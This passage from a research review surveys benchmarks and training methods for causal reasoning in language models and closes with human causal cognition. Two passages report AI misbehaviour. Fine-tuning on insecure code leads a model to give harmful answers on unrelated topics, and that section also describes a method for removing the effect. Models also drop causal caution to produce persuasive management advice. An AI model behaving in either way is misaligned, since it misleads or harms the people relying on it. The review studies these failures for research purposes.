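Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have most likely seen CLADDER questions in training and learned their surface patterns. There is some evidence for this, since more than 20 other evaluations have used CLADDER data and many public websites host copies. Other researchers also noticed OpenAI's o4-mini producing text in CLADDER's style without being asked. Seeing the data would raise scores considerably, as four open models that started at 52% to 64% all passed 80% after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples. But the leading models' training data are secret, so exposure is likely but not proven.

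Some of the scores fit this explanation badly. In the collider-bias questions, two variables have a common effect but do not influence each other. The correct answer depends only on whether the question is worded as "does one affect the other" or "does one not affect the other", and the forest learned this pattern perfectly. A model that had learned CLADDER's patterns should have learned this one, the easiest. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70% on these questions with reasoning, and the earlier GPT-5.2 only 59%.

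On counterfactuals with fixed rules, the forest did no better than chance, while GPT-5.5 scored 94%. Reasoning also raised GPT-5.5's overall score by 13 points, although a memorised pattern should help even when a model answers immediately. These results suggest that the models work out at least some of their answers. However, a language model might have learned subtler patterns than the forest can use, and might need to write out several steps to apply them.

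The scores are also evidence against a simple version of the parrot theory. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored between 94% and 95% on all four published versions of CLADDER. One version replaces the variables with meaningless words, so reciting causal facts would not help. Reciting them would lower the score on another version, which uses relations that contradict common sense.

### Deleting what the solver should need

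Clarke and colleagues found that deleting the background conditions and the graph lowered frontier models' accuracy by only a few points. They take this as evidence that the models ignore the information that causal reasoning requires.

That does not quite follow, because a solver can often guess what is missing. In the invented question, the probabilities for each combination of weather and clothing, together with the share of sunny days, strongly suggest that weather is the variable to adjust for. A reader who had never seen the graph could still apply the right formula. People would also assume that sun affects clothing, not the reverse. The deletions do show that ignoring the graph rarely lowers a solver's score on CLADDER, which is a serious fault in a test of reasoning from graphs.

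Clarke and colleagues then removed the first probability, the second, or all of them from the questions. This left too little information to calculate an answer, so they expected accuracy to fall to 50%, but it stayed between 11 and 21 points above that.

A solver that has only one of the two numbers it needs can still beat 50% by guessing well. Suppose a question asks whether an action raises the probability of some outcome, but gives only the probability with the action, p. If the missing probability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, it is below p with probability p. The best guess is therefore "yes" when p is above one half and "no" otherwise. This guess is right with probability max(p, 1 − p), which averages 75% if p is also uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The solver can therefore score 25 points above chance without having seen any CLADDER data.

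Removing every probability leaves a model with less information, but the stories still provide clues. In the version of CLADDER with the most ordinary stories, the effects consistently run in one direction, and anyone can guess whether setting an alarm makes it more likely to ring. A model that guesses this way is using causal knowledge, although the test was meant to measure calculation. The guess would be a fault only if the model presented it as a calculated answer.

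Small changes in wording sometimes mattered much more than these deletions. The researchers ran questions 100 times each on GPT-5.2, then removed one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model answered one question correctly every time until they deleted "hard" from "hard-working", after which it was almost always wrong. It answered a nearly identical question correctly only 8% of the time.

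This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 was unreliable on these questions, but they were only about how likely something was overall. Answering them takes probability arithmetic, not causal inference. The model also seems to have answered without extended reasoning, and using extended reasoning raises its accuracy on this kind of question from 75% to 99%.

### Chance scores on CounterBench

If models had learned to reason about causes, they should also do well on similar questions from another source. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,200 counterfactual questions with made-up names and strict rules. In a shortened version of one, Nuv causes Druk, the absence of Druk causes Plog, and Plog leads through several steps to Wrox. The model is asked whether Wrox would occur without Nuv. It would, because Druk would then be absent, which causes Plog and eventually Wrox. The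 test measures reasoning from a given causal graph, and knowing causal facts about the real world doesn't help.

Clarke and colleagues gave CounterBench to OpenAI models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and every model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. Half of the correct answers are "yes", so these scores are no better than chance. They conclude that success on CLADDER does not carry over to CounterBench.

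The prompt explains some of these scores. Clarke and colleagues asked for a one-word answer, and a model without a reasoning mode then has no room to work through a chain of seven events. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy depended heavily on how they asked:

- With no special instructions, it scored 52.8%.
- When the prompt told it to write down the graph, identify the type of question and calculate step by step, it scored 75.8%.
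- With worked examples and an instruction to check each step, it scored 89.4%.

DeepSeek-V3 improved in the same way, from 51.9% to 91.8%. The worked examples taught the method as well as giving the model more room to work, so the highest scores don't measure how well a model would do unaided. In a sample of errors made under the second prompt, 86% came from applying the rules wrongly rather than from misreading the graph.

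The scores of the reasoning models are harder to explain. GPT-5.5 can work through a problem before giving its one-word answer, yet it scored 50.3% with reasoning switched on, far below the older GPT-4o's score with step-by-step instructions. The same model reached 94% on CLADDER's counterfactuals with fixed rules, which look much like CounterBench questions. Perhaps GPT-5.5 had learned only CLADDER's patterns. But a fault in the prompt or the scoring could also explain the low score, and so could giving the same answer to every question, as several models did in the tests by Chen and colleagues. Counting the yes and no answers and reading a few dozen of the model's solutions would help to separate these possibilities.

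Two doctoral students trained in causal inference answered 200 of the test's questions and agreed with the answer key 97.75% of the time, so most of the key is probably sound. But they had first practised with detailed guidelines, and would have learned the test's conventions.

One of those conventions is unusual. In an example from Chen and colleagues' prompt, pexu causes kraz, pexu without kraz causes hwax, and hwax causes rukz. The question is whether rukz would occur without kraz, given that hwax was observed. But hwax can never occur under these rules, because pexu always causes kraz.

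The question makes sense only if the observation comes from the imagined world where someone has removed kraz, and the paper's formal definition does place it there. In Pearl's framework, an observation normally describes what actually happened, so a careful solver might call the question contradictory. Only 250 of the 1,200 questions include an observed condition, and in many of those both readings give the same answer, so the paper's convention cannot explain scores at chance across the whole test.

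The random forest scored 79.1% on CounterBench, far above every language model in the comparison. Clarke and colleagues describe this as successful transfer from CLADDER, but the forest was at chance on the CLADDER questions that most resemble CounterBench, so it is hard to see what it could have transferred. Whatever the reason, surface features predict many of CounterBench's answers, so a high score on it would need the same scrutiny as a high score on CLADDER.

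### Causes in a particular case

Doctors and investigators usually have to work out causes from a written account of what happened, rather than from a list of probabilities. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on this with 4,145 short passages and three questions about each. One passage describes a man with a blocked artery who waited four hours for treatment. The questions are what caused the poor blood supply to his heart, what would happen if doctors reopened the artery, and whether earlier detection would have reduced the damage.

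The researchers tried to prevent models from answering from memory. They showed candidate pairs of events to three advanced models without the passage, and kept a pair only if all three saw no inherent causal link. With five options per question, guessing would score 20%. Without worked examples, the models scored (in per cent):

| Model | Cause in the passage | Effect of a new action | Counterfactual |
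|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0 | 78.1 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-Next (reasoning) | 90.4 | 77.5 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-Next (no reasoning) | 89.6 | 75.1 | 64.5 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 78.0 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.2 | 78.2 | 62.1 |

Every model scored lower on questions about actions than on questions about causes, and lowest on counterfactuals. Li and colleagues found that mistakes about causes mostly came from true but irrelevant details in the passage. On questions about actions and counterfactuals, models more often departed from what the passage said. A few worked examples raised Gemini 3 Pro's counterfactual score to 77.5%, still well below its score on causes.

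The questions get harder in the order of Pearl's three levels, but the first is easier for another reason too. Li and colleagues call it causal discovery, but the passage states or implies the answer, so the task is mainly careful reading and doesn't require working out a graph from data. For the other two kinds of question, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the imagined conditions and the correct answers, which people then edited. How much can be inferred about what would have happened to a patient is partly a matter of judgement, so some of the drop may come from questions whose answers are less certain. Zhao and colleagues add that the passages come largely from Wikipedia and news, and may be a poor guide to performance on real medical records.

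### When the data mislead

The numbers in a CLADDER question are always correct and complete, but real data often contain traps. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du et al., 2025) tested models on several of them, including conditioning on a common effect and survivorship bias, where the record omits the cases that failed.

Many people fall into the second trap. Suppose half of a college's applicants are good at sport, half are good at exams, and the two are unrelated. The college admits everyone who is good at one or both. Among its students, half of those who are good at exams are also good at sport, but all of those who are poor at exams are good at sport. A record that covers only students therefore makes sport look harmful to exam results. To avoid the mistake, an analyst has to ask how people got into the record, which is part of discovery.

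According to Clarke and colleagues, Du and colleagues found that a model's conclusions changed with the labels on the variables. Labels allowed GPT-4 to name the cause in so many of Kıcıman's pairs. A model that relies on labels will do well when the data match what people expect, but may miss an effect that contradicts those expectations.

### Caution that disappears in advice

Sometimes the right answer is that the data do not show what causes what. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested whether models say so. He wrote six scenarios about companies adopting AI, each with a correlation that has an obvious alternative explanation. In one, a firm's staff took 40% less time to write reports after adopting AI, but the firm had improved its working methods at the same time. In another, companies with AI agents held fewer meetings, perhaps because they had bought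 the agents to cut meetings.

Okumura put each scenario to four models in two ways. The academic prompt asked for an examination "from the perspective of causal relationships". The practical prompt asked for management advice. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder or reverse causation. Each model gave 60 responses to each kind of prompt. In a separate run of the practical prompts, Okumura followed each answer with a one-sentence request to reconsider it from the perspective of causal relationships. The share of cautious responses, in per cent, was:

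| Model | Academic prompt | Practical prompt | After the request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 17 | 93 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 18 | 98 |
| GPT 5.5 | 100 | 17 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 7 | 73 |

Nearly all the cautious responses to the practical prompt came from one scenario, in which the manager asked how to judge whether to adopt AI and 34 of 40 responses were cautious. In the other five scenarios, the manager wanted a proposal or an explanation to present to colleagues, and only 1 of the 200 responses named a specific problem. An ice-cream seller who asked for help presenting a free-shorts campaign might well get a persuasive presentation.

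Okumura concludes that the models have the ability but do not use it when someone wants practical help. Their recovery after one sentence supports this conclusion and fits the earlier distinction between a model's ability to discuss causes and its use of that knowledge in another task. Okumura suspects that training models to be helpful is partly responsible for the failure, though the experiment did not test this.

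The size of the gap is less certain. The academic prompt mentioned causal relationships and the practical one did not, so the comparison partly measures the effect of a hint. Claude Opus 4.7 scored all the responses, including its own. Okumura checked 50 of them without seeing Opus's scores and agreed on 90%, but all 50 were Opus's own answers to the practical prompt.

Caution was also the right response in all six scenarios. A model that mentioned confounders whenever a prompt contained the word "causal" would have looked fully cautious under the academic prompt and after the request to reconsider, even if it could not distinguish weak evidence from strong. A scenario based on a well-run randomised trial would have tested that ability, because the right advice there is to accept the effect as real.

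## Does acting in the world or special training remove the weakness?

A well-run randomised trial is convincing because chance decides who gets the treatment, so nothing about a patient can influence both the treatment and the recovery. The same method settles the earlier two-variable example, in which X and Y each equal 1 in 50% of cases and match in 80%. If someone sets X to 1 in twenty new cases, Y should be 1 in about 16 of them if X causes Y, and in about 10 if it doesn't. If X isn't the cause, the experimenter can set Y to 1 in twenty more. X should then be 1 in about 16 of those if Y causes X, and in about 10 if a hidden common cause drives both. Forty experiments are usually enough to distinguish these three explanations, which a million passive records could not do.

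Acting helps only if the reason for the action doesn't also affect the outcome. Suppose the ice-cream seller hands out free shorts on sunny days and bans them on cloudy ones. On days with shorts, 90% of people buy ice cream, and on days without them, 25% do. If the seller's log leaves out the weather, shorts seem to increase sales even more than they did before. A system that learns by acting can make the same mistake if it chooses its actions using information that its record omits.

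### Learning from other people's experiments

A network that learns offline can't run experiments, but its data may include the results of experiments that other people ran. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental for someone who only reads the paper. If a log of X and Y includes some cases marked "X set by coin toss", a network can learn the effect of X from those cases just as the experimenter did.

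From such a log, a network can learn the effect of one particular variable. Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a network can also learn from recordings how to experiment, and so work out a causal structure that is not in the recordings.

Their first test used five variables, A to E, joined by a new causal graph in every episode. The player first had five steps to explore, enough to set each variable once and see what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible. An expert program set every variable in turn, worked out the graph and chose the best action. The network learned only by predicting the expert's actions from recordings.

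In every training graph, D had no influence on E, direct or indirect, though the two could still be correlated through a common cause. The researchers then let the network act in new graphs where the strongest influence on E ran through D. The network set each variable, detected that D affected E, and used D to reach the goal, with close to the best possible reward. If it had been relying on causal facts memorised in training, it would not have used D.

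A player could also earn a good reward here with simpler rules, such as repeating the setting that had given the highest value of E or picking the variable that correlated most strongly with E. The network's choices matched the expert's significantly better than they matched any of these rules. In a version with ten variables and a cue showing which five mattered, the network also learned to experiment on only those five, even when no recording had contained that combination.

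These results contradict a strong reading of Pearl's 2018 argument, under which a system trained only to fit data could never reason about actions. They are consistent with the hierarchy theorem, because the recordings contained interventions and the network could make its own interventions when tested. In a follow-up experiment, the network needed to intervene during testing rather than only observe the variables.

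The setup also avoids the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, in which a network treats its own guess as if a knowledgeable expert had made it. The expert in this setup learned the graph from experiments whose results the network also received, so the expert's choices didn't depend on any information hidden from the network.

Explanations helped in harder tasks. In one, a network was rewarded for picking the object that was the odd one out in colour, shape or texture. It had to find out which feature currently counted by changing an object's features and testing the result. Networks learned this more readily when they also had to predict a sentence explaining each result, such as that shape was the feature that mattered. In a separate experiment, the rewarded object was always unique in all three features, so the network could not tell from the reward which one counted. Networks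 that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those with explanations about texture chose by texture.

Lampinen and colleagues also gave a text version of the game to Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which two of the features mattered, and it then had to discover that the third feature mattered. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers had also selected the examples that worked best on the two familiar features, so the model had a lot of help.

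The experiments were run under favourable conditions. The graphs were small and had no loops, the network had an input and an action for every variable, and the supply of near-perfect demonstrations was unlimited. Text from the web describes experiments much less systematically. Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to produce more robust strategies, and they mention an earlier study by Kosoy and colleagues in which networks that copied recordings explored poorly.

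### Which objects turn on the machine?

Kosoy and colleagues had used the blicket test, which psychologists developed to study how children learn about causes. Some objects are "blickets", and putting them on a machine can make it light up. Under an "any" rule, one blicket is enough. Under an "all" rule, the machine lights up only when every blicket is on it. The player has to find out which objects are blickets and which rule applies.

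*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a text game for language models. Each game had four or eight objects, two of them blickets, and the model could add or remove one object per step for up to 32 steps. Models did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse under the "all" rule than under the "any" rule.

The "all" rule isn't inherently harder than the "any" rule. With four objects there are 32 possible explanations, since each object may or may not be a blicket and there are two rules. Suppose A and B are the blickets. Under the "any" rule, testing each object alone gives the full answer in four tests, because A and B light the machine and the others don't. Under the "all" rule, none of these tests lights the machine, and at least eleven explanations remain. But a player who instead tests every group of three solves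 the "all" rule in four tests, because the machine stays off only when A or B is missing. That strategy does badly under the "any" rule, where every group of three lights the machine. A player who always starts with single objects is in effect assuming the "any" rule.

GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed this with a program that calculated the most informative action at each step. It solved every game and needed about as many actions under either rule. Some language models, including DeepSeek's reasoning model, sometimes explored less efficiently than a program that moved objects at random.

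Poor experiments were only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the models the results of the program's well-chosen experiments, every model improved under the "all" rule, but only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score, and the others still misread good evidence. The researchers reduced the bias by having a model list many different explanations, treat them as equally likely, and choose steps that would rule out as many as possible. The machine itself did not change, so the models had the knowledge to do better but did not organise their search well.

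A newer comparison includes people. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave a four-object version to adults and six language models. A player had to get both the rule and the exact set of objects right. The success rates below are in per cent, and the last column counts only games that the player solved:

| Player | "Any" rule | "All" rule | Tests in solved "all" games |
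|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who chose their own tests | 94 | 67 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 92 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96 | 63 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79 | 42 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100 | 33 | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 75 | 25 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 46 | 4 | 12.0 |

Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models generally scored below the top human players, but they chose those players for their perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules, and it used slightly fewer tests when it solved an "all" game. Each test has two possible results, so a perfect experimenter would need only about five tests to separate 32 explanations. Both GPT-5 and the adults ran about twice that many.

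The sample is effectively smaller than 24 games per rule, because each model played the same six arrangements four times, at a setting that makes its answers vary little between repeats. GPT-5 also did not play the eight-object game, which was much harder for the models of 2025. Still, its result shows that a bias towards the "any" rule is not a fixed limit of language models.

The human part of the experiment gives some evidence of why acting helps. Under the "all" rule, 69% of people who ran their own tests found the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's. Only 12% succeeded in another group, who proposed tests but saw the results of other people's, which suggests that planning an experiment is useless, or even distracting, without seeing its result.

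Language models also tend to choose tests that fit their current hypothesis. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models three numbers that satisfied a hidden rule. The models had to find the rule by proposing other triples and being told whether each one fitted. If the rule is "increasing numbers" and a model has seen 2, 4, 6, it may guess "even numbers going up by two" and test 8, 10, 12. That triple fits both the guess and the real rule, so the test can't show that the guess is wrong. Testing 1, 2, 3 would have refuted the guess, because that triple fits only the real rule.

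Models that tried more triples contradicting their current guess found the rule more often. Two prompts that psychologists had designed to encourage such tests in people raised the average success rate of the six reasoning models from 42% to 56%. The prompts were less reliable for the five models without extended reasoning, and one of them, which asked for a pair of complementary rules, lowered those models' average success rate from about 19% to 13%. Jhaveri and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the improved behaviour and report that it carried over to a different puzzle, the blicket test.

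These puzzles limit the possible answers much more than science does. In the blicket test, a correct explanation is always on a short list. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) argues that no system evaluated on such tasks has shown that it can revise the list when nothing on it fits.

### Discovering the rules of a game

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a set of games whose rules players have to discover by playing. People can solve all of the games. The best frontier model at release scored 0.50%, according to figures the foundation revised in April. By July, the foundation had measured 30% for Claude Opus 5, and in September it measured 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. It got the Astra score with its Standard harness, software that connects models to the games in the same way for every developer. Astra scored 99.9% with other software that used OpenAI's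 features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

These scores are strong evidence that language models, though trained mainly on text, can now learn how an unfamiliar environment responds to their actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that an agent competent at long tasks must have roughly this knowledge, which they describe with transition probabilities.

Causal inference with hidden confounders is harder than playing a game, however. Each move in a game is an intervention, and its effect soon appears on the screen. The player has all the information its move was based on, so no hidden cause affects both the move and the result. It can also try again when the result is unclear. An analyst with hospital records has none of these advantages. Doctors chose the treatments for reasons that may be missing from the records, and the analyst can't treat the same patients again.

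Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to test this harder kind of thinking in *CausalGame*. An agent plays a drone designer who runs small experiments and must distinguish causes from correlations and recognise hidden biases. The researchers compare the difficulty to early evidence that high altitude protected people from cholera, when the real cause was contaminated water lower down. All 29 frontier agents consistently failed to recover the causal relationships they needed to solve the games. The paper dates from July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, so agents might since have improved here as they did on ARC-AGI-3. Still, *CausalGame* shows that letting an agent run experiments is not enough if it cannot recognise what might be distorting the results.

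### Training on simulated causes

Developers can also try to teach causal reasoning directly. The main obstacle is a shortage of correct answers to train on, since experiments are expensive and nobody can observe how a past case would have gone if something had been different. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) gets round this with simulators, which are computer programs containing a complete causal model. The researchers find the right answer to any causal question by running the program.

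In a small invented example of the method, a program sets Zorb to a hidden number U, and sets Mipe to Zorb plus another hidden number V. In one case Zorb is 2 and Mipe is 5. What would Mipe have been if Zorb had been 4? The solver works out that V must be 3, then replaces Zorb with 4 and gets 7. With ten variables and more complicated rules, it is easy to lose track.

Astorga and colleagues used this method to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. The model attempted each question, the simulator checked the answer, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions. Training began with simulators of two variables and moved up to four, six and eight. This worked better than spending the same number of questions on only the smallest or only the largest simulators. They then tested the model on new simulators with up to ten variables. Some had meaningless variable names,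 as in training, and others had medical ones. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Meaningless variables | Medical variables |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 14.7 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 39.2 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 22.5 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 25.8 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7 | 60.9 |

Answers to questions about actions had to give the value of every variable, so guessing rarely worked and the scores cannot be compared with those on yes-or-no tests.

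The training partly transferred to medical problems. The small model gained 24 percentage points on the kind of problem it had practised and 13 on medical ones, where it still did worse than Qwen3-4B, a slightly larger and newer model without this training. It also improved on medical problems written in ordinary English. Surprisingly, practice on programs helped more with these than practice on English descriptions of meaningless variables, and practice on both helped most.

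The designers supplied the whole causal model in every question, and nearly all the simulators were deterministic. The training therefore improves reasoning from a known causal graph but does not teach a model to find the graph. A model that reasons perfectly from the wrong graph will still give bad advice. Astorga and colleagues suggest that later versions could ask a model to fill in missing parts of the causal description, which would begin to address this problem.

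### Removing the familiar words

A language model may answer a causal question by recalling which events usually go together in text instead of following the stated rules. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, try to prevent this by having another language model replace each event in a question, such as a husband setting an alarm, with a random capital letter. They then train and test the first model on questions in this form.

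Gui and Ji trained another copy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on CLADDER and on PrOntoQA, a test of deduction from stated rules. They trained on questions that agree with common sense and also tested on questions that contradict it. When the model wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy on the contradictory questions was, in per cent:

| Test | Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with letters |
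|---|---|---|---|
| CLADDER | 100 examples | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| CLADDER | 90% of the data | 95.7 | 94.6 |
| PrOntoQA | 100 examples | 70.8 | 82.5 |
| PrOntoQA | 90% of the data | 74.0 | 93.0 |

On PrOntoQA, ordinary training left the model dependent on familiar facts even with plenty of examples, and the letters largely fixed this. On CLADDER, the letters' advantage disappeared with more data. The models Gui and Ji tested at the outset also did about as well on CLADDER's contradictory questions as on its ordinary ones, so familiar events probably weren't misleading them much. With 100 examples, the letters may have helped simply by making the questions more alike. They also leave CLADDER's other surface patterns intact, such as the order of the probabilities.

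The method assumes that the correct answer depends only on the logical structure of the question, not on what the events are. That is true of a puzzle that states every relevant fact, but not of most real data, where people need background knowledge to choose between graphs. If the variables in the shorts example were called K, M and R, nobody could rule out the graph in which clothing causes sunny weather.

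### Rewarding answers that a program can check

Many recent reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, where a program rewards the model if its final answer is correct. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that this training makes models rely less on spurious features. The study looked at causation inside the model's own problem solving, specifically whether its written steps affect its answer.

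Their method was a set of interventions. They replaced a model's written steps with random ones and checked whether its accuracy fell. Separately, they added a misleading hint to the question, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. Ideally, the model's answer should depend on the steps rather than the hint.

GPT-4 met this standard on two of six tasks. On addition, random steps hardly changed its accuracy, so it was not using the steps. The wrong hint lowered its accuracy from 99.8% to 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1, which had learned from checkable answers, met the standard on five of six tasks. On addition, random steps lowered its accuracy from 99.6% to 27.8%, while the wrong hint lowered it only to 97.8%.

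These two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them does not alone isolate the effect of training. Fu and colleagues also compared training methods and found that models trained to copy a reasoning model's written solutions did not improve in the same way. They report that reliance on spurious features fell steadily during reinforcement learning.

A model that has learned to ignore wrong hints has become less sensitive to one kind of misleading cue, but not necessarily better at noticing a confounder in sales data. The training also requires a way to check answers. A program can check an answer in mathematics, but checking a drug's estimated effect requires an experiment or a trusted causal model. If the reward depended on matching historical records, reinforcement learning would strengthen whatever predicted those records, including shortcuts. Even if the correct answers were known,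 rewarding only the final answer would strengthen the habit of comparing two probabilities in CLADDER, because that habit usually gives the right answer.

Special training can create new causal confusion. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on insecure computer code and found that it then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This did not happen when the training data gave an educational reason for the same code. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) explains this as confounding, because whoever designed the data determined both the task (writing insecure code) and the apparent character of the writer (someone hiding malicious intent). The two always occurred together, so the model learned both.

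As a remedy, the researchers fine-tune the model once and find the direction in which its weights changed most coherently. They then discard that model and fine-tune again from the start, blocking any change in that direction. In the insecure-code experiment, this removed all the harmful answers they measured and kept 98% of the performance on the task. In another experiment, which trained the model on bad medical advice, it reduced harmful answers about fivefold.

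The method works without anyone naming the unwanted trait in advance, but it assumes that the trait pushes the weights in a consistent direction, and more strongly than the task does. It also assumes that the task is varied enough to push them in many directions. If the strongest direction belonged to the task, blocking it would damage what the developers wanted to teach. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend that someone who knows the subject inspect the direction before removing it.

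### Estimating effects from a table

Some researchers have trained networks to estimate the effect of an action from a table of records, as an analyst would. Two examples from 2025 are Do-PFN, by Robertson and colleagues, and CausalPFN, by Balazadeh and colleagues. Both are transformers trained on a very large number of simulated data sets. The designers know the true effect in each data set because they wrote the simulator. The network is given the observational table and learns to predict what an intervention would do. It can then estimate effects from a new table without further training.

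This looks like a way round the hierarchy theorem, since the new table contains no interventions. The missing information comes from the simulators. Take the two-variable record again, and suppose that among the simulators that produce such a record, X causes Y in half and Y causes X in the other half. The best prediction for P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is then

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65,

although the true value is 0.8 or 0.5. If the designers had made X the cause in 90% of those simulators, the network would learn to answer 0.77 for exactly the same table. Adding rows to the table would not change either answer. The network has learned to apply its designers' beliefs about which causal structures are common, and its estimates will be good where those beliefs are right.

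Do-PFN's simulators cover a wide variety of causal structures, so its user does not have to supply a causal graph. Robertson and colleagues tested it mainly on simulated data, which may resemble the training cases more closely than real data would. CausalPFN makes a stronger assumption, because all its simulators satisfy ignorability, which means that nothing unrecorded influences both the treatment and the outcome once the recorded variables are taken into account. Balazadeh and colleagues report that CausalPFN performed better on average than specialised methods on standard tests of effect estimation.

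If that condition fails, the network cannot detect this from the table. If the table records clothing and ice cream but not the weather, a network trained this way should estimate that free shorts raise sales by 46 percentage points. With the weather included, it should estimate no effect.

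## How do people judge causes, and where do they go wrong?

People, like CausalPFN, need more than a table of records to judge causes. They rely mainly on the order of events, what happens when they act, and their knowledge of mechanisms (the steps by which a cause produces its effect).

### Learning from a few cases

When one event closely follows another, two or three cases can be enough to convince people that the first causes the second. Suppose a lamp comes on at random about once a minute. Someone presses a button, and the lamp comes on within a second. The chance of such a coincidence is about 1 in 60, and the chance of two in a row is about 1 in 3,600. A log that recorded only the day of each event would contain none of this evidence. Krynski (2006), in *The Role of Temporal Factors and Prior Knowledge in Causal Learning*, studied how people use timing and existing knowledge to learn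 everyday facts such as which foods cause allergic reactions.

The order of events can also mislead people. In 2006 David Lagnado and Steven Sloman showed people a virus spreading through a small computer network and asked which computers were connected. People relied on the order in which the virus appeared on the computers, even though the researchers had warned them that delays made this order unreliable.

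Pressing a button is also an intervention, and people usually reason correctly about interventions. Sloman and Lagnado (2015), in *Causality in Thought*, recommend causal graphs as the best standard for judging human reasoning, though they consider the graphs an incomplete description of it. Their earlier experiments support comparing human reasoning with causal graphs. Suppose a fire in a barn would set off a sprinkler. If people see that the sprinkler is off, they infer that there is no fire. If they imagine that someone has disabled the sprinkler, they don't draw that inference.

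Knowledge of mechanisms helps people choose which correlations to take seriously. In 1995 Woo-kyoung Ahn and colleagues described events such as a car accident and let people ask questions to find the cause. People mostly asked about possible mechanisms, such as whether the driver was drunk, and seldom about how often accidents happened to this driver or to others. Few adults conclude from the European figures on storks and births that storks bring babies, because they know where babies come from. Beliefs about mechanisms can also override evidence from correlation and timing, which is a disadvantage when the beliefs are wrong. Many doctors once dismissed the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, partly because they believed bacteria could not survive in stomach acid.

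People judge causes less accurately when they can only watch. In *Cause-effect perception in an object place task* (2026), adults learned from observation how the weight and colour of objects related to whether they broke. They identified the link between weight and breaking 76% of the time and the link between colour and breaking 43%, and they recognised that weight and colour were unrelated 95% of the time. But they had substantial difficulty with the direction of causation, even though this pattern determined it, as in the Corr2Cause example with A → C ← B.

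### What young children infer

*Investigating the development of causal inference by studying variability* describes a version of the blicket test for children aged two to five. An experimenter puts object X on the machine, and it lights up. The experimenter puts object Y on the machine, and nothing happens. The experimenter then puts both objects on together twice, and the machine lights up both times. The child's task is to make the machine go.

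In 2001 Alison Gopnik and colleagues showed children of three and four two sequences in which an object, Y, was placed on a machine three times and the machine lit up on two of them. In the first sequence, another object, X, was also on the machine both times it lit up, and could explain Y's successes. In the second, Y lit the machine by itself. A learner that only counted how often each object accompanied the light would rate Y fairly highly in both sequences. A learner with a causal model would see that X explains every success in the first. The children were much less likely to call Y a "blicket", the name for an object that lights the machine, in the first sequence than in the second.

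David Sobel and colleagues tested a harder inference in 2004. Two objects together lit the machine, and then one of them lit it alone. Four-year-olds mostly decided that the other object was not a blicket, but they were more willing to call it one if earlier trials had shown that blickets were common. The object that lit the machine alone was enough to explain the light, so the two tests gave no evidence either way about the other object, and the children sensibly relied on how common blickets were. They did this after seeing the objects tested only twice.

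### Seeing effects that are not there

Adults usually detect real effects too. According to *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* (2024), people who see a series of cases can generally tell whether a supposed cause promotes or prevents an outcome, and roughly how strongly. They make consistent errors when it has no effect. Here is an invented record of 100 patients and a useless herb:

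| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the herb | 60 | 20 |
| Did not take it | 15 | 5 |

The recovery rate is 75% in both rows, so the difference between the two rates, which psychologists call the contingency, is zero. People who see these cases one at a time tend to conclude that the herb helps. A common explanation is that they give too much weight to the 60 patients who took it and recovered.

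The illusion grows when the outcome is common. The review *Illusions of causality* (2015) reports that people consistently see a stronger effect when the outcome happens 75% of the time than when it happens 25% of the time, even though the supposed cause makes no difference in either case. An early experiment, described in *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect*, found the same with a button and a light. After 40 trials, people thought the button had more control over the light when the light came on often. The illusion also grows when the supposed cause is common, as *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions* (2013) explains.

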